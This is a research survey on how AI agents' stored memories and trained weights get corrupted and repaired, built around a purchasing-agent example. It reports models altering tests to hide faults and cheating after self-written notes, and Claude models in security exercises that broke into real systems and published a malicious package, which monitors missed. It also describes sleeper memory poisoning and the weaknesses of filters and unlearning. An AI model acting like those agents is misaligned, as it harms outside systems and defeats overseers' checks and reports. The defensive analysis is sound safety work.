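In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for an outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every new error repeated the outdated fact.

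The test probably exaggerates the effect of outdated information, because many of the "outdated" facts were true and the updates were invented. In one question, the update changed the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais, who actually wrote it, to Thomas Kyd. The models may have relied partly on what they learned in training.

More encouragingly, Hu and Ramachandran report that Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more almost never followed a plainly outdated note when a trusted tool gave the current value. As before, the exception was a note with a newer date. Even a one-day difference made the larger models much more likely to follow the note, and in the hardest version, the 8-billion-parameter model always followed it. None of these later experiments tested the strongest models now available.

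### When waiting is reasonable

Waiting for a contradiction will correct an old note only if new evidence arrives, the agent recognises that it bears on the note, and the agent then changes what it does. Every parcel tests the purchasing agent's note (c), "Birch delivers in two days", so the agent can keep that note at little risk, especially if it copies each delivery date from the parcel record rather than relying on memory.

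The standing rule (b), "Order from Birch from now on", may by contrast seem better supported each time the agent follows it, because each order adds another record of buying from Birch. Those records contain no information about Arden. A message that Arden has restocked wouldn't explicitly contradict the rule, and the results from *STALE* suggest that many systems would fail to connect the two. The agent should therefore check or withdraw (b) as soon as it learns of the fault.

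Delay also makes it harder to correct a memory by adding true records. If nine out of ten records are false, adding eight true ones reduces the false share to half. If the agent has since written 90 more false records, reaching half takes 98 true ones. The agent could instead withdraw the false records, but it would have to find them all.

An agent can slow the spread of errors, even those it hasn't noticed, by not saving an answer as new evidence when the answer came only from memory. It can link to the old note instead, so it has only one claim to correct if the note proves false.

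## Who can tell that an episode was corrupted?

Every repair after an episode depends on someone working out that something was wrong with it. In the purchasing example, Thursday's report identified the tool and the day. Without that report, the agent would have had no reason to withdraw anything and no date to roll back to.

### Why the discovery often comes late

An attack on an agent's memory can go unnoticed because the planted memory doesn't affect most tasks. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this *sleeper memory poisoning*. The attacker controls only a document, such as a web page or a shared file, that the user asks an assistant to read. Text in the document leads the assistant to save a false memory about the user. The researchers then started a new conversation without the document and tested whether the assistant retrieved the memory and acted on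 it.

When the six tested models managed their own memories, they saved false memories about the user's preferences or beliefs in 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of cases. For memories meant to change how the assistant later used its tools, the range was 6.5% to 97.0%. The next table shows what happened in later conversations.

| Later task | Memory retrieved | Memory affected behaviour once retrieved |
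|---|---|---|
| Conversation, related to the memory | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Conversation, unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Task using tools, related to the memory | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Task using tools, unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

A planted note about paying invoices might have no effect for months, until someone asks the agent to pay one. Even then, the user may not notice. The models often treated the false memory as a preference or requirement and still appeared to do what the user had asked.

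### What detection can catch

Pulipaka and colleagues could often detect their own attack. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the models' internal activity while the models read documents. Given one poisoned and one clean document, the best probes would rank the poisoned one as more suspicious 93% to 99% of the time. But the poisoned documents contained text designed to make the model save something, and a false memory doesn't need such text.

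*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis's filter caught 83.2% of attacks in a test of hidden instructions, and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing suspicious-looking words. Karunanidhi then added 360 plainly worded false memories, three for each of 120 questions. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false memory gave the number as 15.

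The filter rejected none of the 360. The false memories made up only 1.2% of the total, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A filter that reads only the text of a memory can't check how many playlists the user has. It would have accepted "Arden is out of stock" on Tuesday for the same reason.

Checking records one at a time also misses harm that comes from combining them. *MemPoison* (2026) describes attacks in which each record looks plausible and the harm appears only when the agent retrieves several together. For example, "orders under 500 euros don't need approval" and "split large orders into smaller ones" might each be reasonable, but together they would let a purchasing agent place an order of any size without approval.

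Aegis also tries to limit the damage during retrieval by favouring memories from trusted sources. Leaving out some smaller terms, it ranks each memory by

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the request, and wₛ and wₜ are weights that the operator sets. In the experiment, the user's real conversations had a trust value of 0.7, and memories from untrusted sources had 0. An untrusted memory can therefore still rank first if its similarity exceeds that of every real conversation by more than 0.7wₜ/wₛ.

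With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this threshold is 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the default weights did almost nothing. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, which raised the threshold to 0.544. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

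| What the memory contained | Source ignored | Default weights | More weight on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories, the only ones marked untrusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories, with some irrelevant true ones also marked untrusted | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true answers marked untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The 70.0% makes the stronger setting look better than it is, because that setting also removed irrelevant memories that might have distracted the model. In the last row, the stronger setting hid every memory that contained an answer. Aegis treats tool results and web content as untrusted, so the purchasing agent could lose sound stock readings even on days when nothing was wrong. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, but hasn't built or tested this.

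Attackers who plant several records may also leave a pattern in the metadata, the stored details of who wrote each record and when. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) looks for records that share writers, arrive in a burst or come from the same context, and sends only borderline batches to a language model to judge. In tests with 12 attacks, this method raised the median detection rate from 30% to 100% with 67.8% fewer model calls.

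The false-alarm rate should stay below about 8.2%. But if one batch in 1,000 were poisoned, a false-alarm rate at that limit would give operators about 82 false alarms for every real attack. A broken tool probably wouldn't stand out at all, because an agent normally writes its notes about a session close together and in the same context.

The agent's behaviour is another clue, though an ambiguous one. A log might show that an agent retrieved a note and then emailed someone outside the company. The agent might have been misled by a planted note, or it might have been sending a normal order to Birch.

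### Checking a record before acting on it

Another approach is to check a record when it is about to affect something. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, do this for coding agents. In their example, an agent remembers that a branch of a code repository is unprotected and proposes to overwrite its history. The branch is in fact protected. StateWise steps in before the agent acts:

1. It removes or changes one retrieved record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, that record influenced it.
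2. It checks whether the influential records still hold, either by inspecting the repository or by asking the developer about things only the developer can decide.
3. It saves any correction for later tasks and keeps the old record in the history.
4. The agent makes a new plan from the corrected memory, and a separate check decides whether it may go ahead. If an important record is still in doubt, the agent stops.

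Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding tasks, each of which depended on one key record.

| Key record | Correct and safe outcomes | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the bad record prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent still failed more than half of the tasks because it lacked information it needed. This is evidence that an agent should withdraw a doubtful record and then look for the correct value. StateWise also did better than an agent whose memory was correct from the start, so part of its advantage must come from the extra checks rather than from repairing the record.

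In a separate set of 150 cases, agents given a simple reminder to look for current information succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. The corrections also lasted across 32 sequences of four tasks, where agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly after a repair, about the same as agents that had correct memories throughout.

StateWise would need only a way to check Arden's stock before the agent placed an order, not a report that Tuesday's session was corrupted. However, its tests used one faulty record at a time and simulated the developer's answers. The purchasing agent has two bad notes: (a) "Arden is out of stock" and (b) the rule to order from Birch. If StateWise removed either note alone, the other would still lead the agent to order from Birch, so the first step could miss both. StateWise can also select a record for checking because its source links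 it closely to the action, but Peng and colleagues didn't test whether this solves the problem.

### Harmful notes from sound episodes

Sometimes an agent draws a harmful conclusion from an episode in which nothing went wrong. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

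The researchers then gave the models simulated tasks with much higher stakes, including a payment run to an unverified account. With no memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes from the chores, Sonnet acted without it in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Liang and colleagues count a stored note as too broad if it extends a behaviour to situations where the original exchange doesn't justify it. By this standard, a model acting as judge rated 93.0% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction.

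Even an accurate memory can mislead an agent that applies it too widely. The same two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes when they had full transcripts of the original sessions instead of the notes. Keeping the original wording helps, but it doesn't fully prevent unsafe actions.

The same thing happened with technical lessons. Models first updated software tests that were outdated and wrote notes on how they did it. Later they encountered correct tests that had caught broken security features. With their notes, three of the models altered the tests to hide the fault in 77% to 80% of cases, compared with at most 15% without memory. On a separate test of cheating, similar notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues designed their high-stakes scenarios to provoke failures and tested mostly Claude models, so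 these rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

The purchasing agent's note (d), "Don't ask the user about orders under 500 euros", could have this problem. Suppose the user had said only "don't ask me about this box of gloves". The agent would have added the general rule itself, without a broken tool or an attacker, so no fault report would lead anyone to the note. The user would discover the mistake only by reading the note or noticing an order that the agent should have asked about.

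### Recognising a fault from the inside

An agent can see evidence during a corrupted episode that others may not see until much later, but it may misinterpret that evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet.

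In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning throughout the session, the model described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the question.

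The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model didn't have to address the question. But the original's judgement also seemed to get worse as the session went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that it might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none. The rate then rose to about 40% after the system shortened the model's context for the second time.

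Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because of its own momentum. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier. When the researchers inserted a clear statement that a server was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of trials it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

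These results suggest that a fresh session should review a doubtful episode and see the tool results before the agent's explanation of them. Otherwise the explanation may mislead the reviewer too. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

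An agent may also notice that something is wrong but have no way to act on it. In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times before the session ended. In a later test based on a different incident, Anthropic told a model it could end a broken task without penalty. The model did so every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. An agent should therefore have a working way to report a suspected fault and stop.

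Newer models seem less prone to these mistakes. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. None of these tests involved an agent reviewing its own stored notes.

### False reports of corruption

If an agent discards its notes whenever someone reports a fault, an attacker can do damage by reporting one that never happened. A false report that the stock tool had been broken for a month could lead the purchasing agent to discard a month of sound readings.

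Marking true information as untrusted can make an agent much less useful. When the system did this to the true answers in Karunanidhi's experiment, the agent could hardly answer anything. It admitted that it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers, though, so it seldom made things up.

There is also some evidence that models give up right answers too easily. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and then answered again.

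| Peers' answers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Split between right and wrong | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All giving the same wrong answer | 62.9% | Not measured |
| All giving the right answer | Not measured | 51.5% |

Compared with split peers, unanimous wrong peers had a much larger effect than unanimous right ones. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder and half of the split peers already gave the right answer. The effect also varied greatly by model. Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes from 4.1% to 95.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 10.5% to 18.4% in Gemma 2 9B. Asking the models to reflect on their answers made them less likely to change in either direction.

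These were small, older models answering quiz questions, and nobody told them that their memories were corrupt. Even so, an agent shouldn't treat several messages about a broken tool as proof, because they may all repeat the same false claim. It should look for evidence such as an error log or a test reading.

How much evidence an agent needs that a note is false depends on what it plans to do with the note. Suppose that using a false note would cost 50 euros, and that doing without a true one while checking it would cost 5. If p is the probability that the note is false, quarantining it is worthwhile when 50p > 5(1 − p), which means p is above about 9%. If the agent is instead considering permanent deletion, and replacing a true note would cost 200 euros, the condition becomes 50p > 200(1 − p), so p has to be above 80%.

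An agent can quarantine a note on fairly weak evidence but should wait for much stronger evidence before deleting it. An attacker could still keep good notes out of use by reporting one fault after another, so the laboratory also has to decide whose reports count.

### Choosing the judge

Who can best tell depends on what may have gone wrong. The user knows best whether (d) reflects what they asked for, and is well placed to spot the kind of false personal memory that Pulipaka and colleagues planted. The user usually can't tell whether a stock tool was working on Tuesday, but the operator, who runs the agent and its tools, is more likely to know.

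Operators can be wrong too. In Anthropic's incidents, the company itself gave the false information about internet access. An agent that accepted every statement from its operator would have had to ignore the evidence that it was online.

People can check these claims against a log that the agent can't edit, but someone still has to search it. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed some transcripts from sessions with internet access, so a fourth incident, from January 2026, was not found until August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A model reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged and found no other incidents as serious.

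Developers' published guidance deals mainly with whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, says the model should ignore untrusted data by default. The current rules may differ, but under a rule like that, the purchasing agent should ignore an emailed instruction to erase its memory. The email's claim about a broken tool might still be true, though, so the agent would have good reason to check it.

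A ranking of instructions also doesn't determine who is right about a fact. A developer's instructions may outrank a user's, but the user still knows better what they said about small orders. General guidance may also not cover every model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is for the company's mainline models, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The laboratory should therefore write its own rule. The rule could let the agent, the user or the operator quarantine a note, but require the operator to check the log before deleting anything that came from a tool, and require the user to approve any change to (d).

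## Can a conclusion be withdrawn once it is trained into the weights?

A laboratory can quarantine a note because the note is a separate entry. If the developer instead trains the purchasing agent's model on Tuesday's session, the false stock readings change the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and there is no separate entry to quarantine.

Each training step adjusts the weights to make the model slightly more likely to produce the training text. The developer could record Tuesday's adjustments and subtract them on Thursday, but this gives the wrong result because the later steps started from the changed weights. Suppose one weight starts at 0, and each day's training moves it halfway to the value that best fits that day's data. For Tuesday's bad data that value is 10, so the weight moves to 5. For Wednesday's good data it is 2, so the weight moves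 to 3.5. Subtracting Tuesday's change of 5 then gives −1.5, whereas the weight would have ended at 1 without Tuesday's training.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this dependence as one reason why unlearning is hard. Unlearning means turning a trained model into one that could have resulted from training without certain data.

### Restoring a checkpoint and training again

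The developer can restore a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved before Tuesday, and train again on everything except the bad readings. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) shows that this can remove the influence of deleted examples exactly. During the original training, the system records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the size of each step. To delete examples, it goes back to the last checkpoint before the first of them and repeats the training with blanks in their places. After the system deleted a random 5% of the examples from a training run of Pythia 2.8B, all 2.8 billion weights matched those from a separate run that had left out the same examples.

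The test ran on a single graphics processor with fixed software, and the method works only if the developer kept these records. It can also require repeating much of the training. If k bad examples lie at random points in the training run, the first comes on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through, and the developer has to repeat everything after it. On average, that is half the run with one bad example and 90% of it with nine. Tuesday's readings take less computation to remove because they all arrived together, near the end.

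Retraining also doesn't change the transcripts of later sessions. If the model kept ordering from Birch on Wednesday because of what it had learned on Tuesday, training on Wednesday's transcript will still teach it to order from Birch. The developer would have to leave out those orders too, which requires knowing what led to them.

### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining with a method called SISA, which divides the data into *shards*, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A bad example affects only the model trained on its shard. SISA also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training data one at a time, and saves a checkpoint before each addition.

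Suppose there are ten shards with four slices each. Training one shard's model takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of work, because each stage uses all the slices added so far. All ten models take 100 units. The developer repeats only the last stage, which takes 4 units, if the bad example is in a shard's last slice, and all four stages, which takes 10 units, if it is in the first. The average across the four slices is 7.5 units, about a thirteenth of the work of training all ten models.

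The saving shrinks when there are many bad examples. Thirty bad examples assigned at random to the ten shards would affect 9.6 shards on average. A developer who expects faults to affect whole sessions should therefore keep each session in one shard.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a dataset of purchases, it handled eight deletions 4.6 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, it handled 39 deletions only 1.4 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had seen too little data. Starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy loss on such harder tasks to about two points. Voting among the models also suits tasks with a fixed list of answers better than it suits an agent that writes emails and plans.

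### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods try to remove the effect of bad data with much less computation. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model that they trained to judge film reviews. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation the original training used.

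One attack aimed to make the image classifier worse in general. The table gives some of the results with 2.5% of the data poisoned.

| Repair | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Reverse the training steps on the bad data | 10.0% (chance) |
| Retrain only the last layers | 43.3% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" copy of the model | 84.2% |
| Keep training on the clean data | 86.7% |
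| Retrain from the start without the bad data | 89.2% |

Training for longer on clean data worked almost as well as retraining from scratch, but it typically failed against attacks with a narrow target, even when general accuracy stayed high. In one such attack, GPT-2 learned to give a wrong answer about any review that contained the word "Disney". None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison.

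Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoned training is hard to undo. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so reversing their effect takes more steps. They also move the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the effect of clean examples, so more clean training doesn't move them back. The evidence for both reasons comes from much simpler models. If the second reason holds for agents, a false belief about the supplier Arden could survive months of training on uncorrupted sessions about other suppliers.

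The usual test for unlearning, which checks whether the model still does suspiciously well on the deleted examples, would have missed much of this, because most of the methods passed it. Pawelczyk and colleagues also hid random noise in some training examples and measured whether the repaired model still responded to that exact noise. By this measure, traces of the deleted data remained. These were small models, but *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack, even when the developer knew exactly which data were bad.

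### When only some of the bad data is known

After an attack, the developer's list of bad data is likely to be incomplete. Even full retraining can then fail, because the model learns the same thing again from the remaining poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that with 1% of the training data manipulated, retraining didn't remove the damage even when the developer had found 80% of the manipulated examples.

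One approximate method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, nevertheless removed one kind of poison from a model when given only 10% of the poisoned examples. It weakens the weights that matter most for the known bad examples, so it can also affect what the model learned from similar, undetected ones. The method lowered accuracy by 5.68% on average in the tests in *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), and their improved version lowered it by 1.41%.

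*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for developers who no longer have the training data. The developer briefly trains the model on a small set of new examples with the same kind of fault, which makes the fault worse, and measures how the weights change. Subtracting a multiple of that change from the original weights should then reduce the fault. The developer still has to know what kind of fault to imitate.

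An agent that records where its notes came from can trace a strange decision back to its source, and it would help to be able to do the same with training examples. Li, Li and colleagues tried this in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, starting from a single example of bad behaviour. They found that even the most advanced version of the standard technique couldn't reliably identify the responsible data.

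### Repairing a trained skill

MemoRepair, which withdraws and rebuilds everything that came from a faulty record, also covers skills stored as weights. Zhao and colleagues tested this on an adapter trained to help a seven-billion-parameter model use software tools. They used the provenance graph to identify one set of examples to forget and another to preserve. The table compares full retraining with three of the seven approximate methods they tried.

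| Repair | Bad material suppressed | Ability retained | Passed validation | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 91.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| BLUR | 88.2% | 91.9% | 82.1% | 3.7 |
| LUNE | 86.4% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| RMU | 78.9% | 91.1% | 71.6% | 1.5 |

Without any repair, the suppression score was 8.7%. LUNE, MemoRepair's default method, therefore achieved most of retraining's improvement in about an eighth of the computing time. About 15% of the skills it repaired failed validation.

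Repairing only the weights with LUNE wasn't enough, because the agent could still read old summaries and procedures, and 83.4% of its later actions still used invalid information. Withdrawing only the stored records reduced this to zero, but the suppression score stayed at 12.5%, so the agent needed both repairs.

These results look better than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, but the tests measure different things. Suppressing a behaviour doesn't prove that its influence is gone, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim exact erasure. They also assumed a complete record of which examples were bad.

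### Right answers and wrong decisions

A model that answers correctly after a repair may still make bad decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per fact, and trained matching models on true ones. The models then played a game that never appeared in training. In it, each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about which of eight cities is a country's capital, and a fixed rule picked a city from its answers.

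When asked directly, the misled models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matching models. But the share of correct picks fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, so the false training also led to errors with no obvious connection to the false answer. Some changed picks involved facts the model still got right when asked directly.

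Tian and Rizoiu then trained misled models on the true statements. In the version where false statements had replaced the true ones, the models again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

This result comes from three runs. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, with accuracy after correction at 82.7%. Each fact was also repeated a thousand times, far more than one session would contain.

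A second experiment used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183, so a developer who searched the answers for that number would have missed the other eight false accounts.

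Asking the purchasing agent "Does Arden have stock?" would therefore be a poor test of a repair. The developer should give the repaired model a range of orders and compare its choices with those of a model that was never trained on Tuesday's session.

### Checking claims before the model learns them

If removal is this uncertain, it may be better to filter out false claims before a model trains on them. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tested several filters on small models learning from a stream of claims about real facts and invented people. In the main comparisons, 30% of the claims were false.

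Some continual learning methods train mainly on whatever surprises the model, to concentrate on what is new. But a lie about a familiar fact is also surprising. A model trained this way came to assert 99.5% of such lies, compared with 88.9% for a model trained on a random selection of the same size.

Testing the model after each update and undoing bad updates didn't filter out the lies either. With a simulated judge that was right 70% of the time, the tests caused about 38 rollbacks per run. Adding the tests lowered the share of lies in what the model learned from 15.3% to 14.7%, but it also lowered the share of new facts the model learned from 67% to 40%. The tests covered unrelated knowledge, which one false fact barely affects.

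Such tests are more useful when bad data makes a model worse in general. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that excluded bad examples and kept the old checkpoint whenever retraining lowered performance. On a set of trivia questions, it finished 43 points ahead of simple retraining.

Another of Metales and Grabenheinrich's filters held back claims that strongly contradicted what the original model believed. It stopped 77% of lies about known facts, but also 75% of true updates to such facts. Letting through held-back claims that a trusted source confirmed solved much of this problem. With sources available for half the claims and a judge that was right 90% of the time, lies fell from 44 to 24 per 1,000 learned claims. But when an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the rate rose to 65, which was worse than with the judge alone.

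The contradiction filter did no better than chance on lies about invented people, because the model had no earlier beliefs about them for the lies to contradict. It would do no better on Tuesday's stock reading, for the same reason.

### When an episode should change the weights

None of the purchasing agent's five notes should be trained into the weights. Arden's stock can change within days, and the user can change a spending limit at any time. If such facts stay in external memory, the laboratory can at least find a false one and withdraw it.

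Training makes more sense for skills that the agent uses in many episodes and whose results can be checked, such as comparing price lists or looking up a note's source before relying on it. Facts can stay in the agent's notes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that training with checkable rewards can improve how agents use the experience they have kept.

The laboratory should also wait before training on a session. If most tool faults are discovered within a few days, training only on sessions at least two weeks old would have kept Tuesday's readings out. The delay does little harm because the agent can use its notes in the meantime. Waiting wouldn't stop every attack, since a planted memory can go unnoticed for months.

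When the laboratory does train, it should put the new learning in an adapter and leave the main weights unchanged. *BLADE* (2026) points out that switching off an adapter leaves the original model intact. If the laboratory trains a separate adapter for each batch of sessions, starting from the original model each time, it can remove one batch without losing the others. It would have to retrain any adapter trained while Tuesday's was switched on, because that adapter may depend on Tuesday's. To do so, it needs to keep the transcripts and a list of which sessions went into which adapter.
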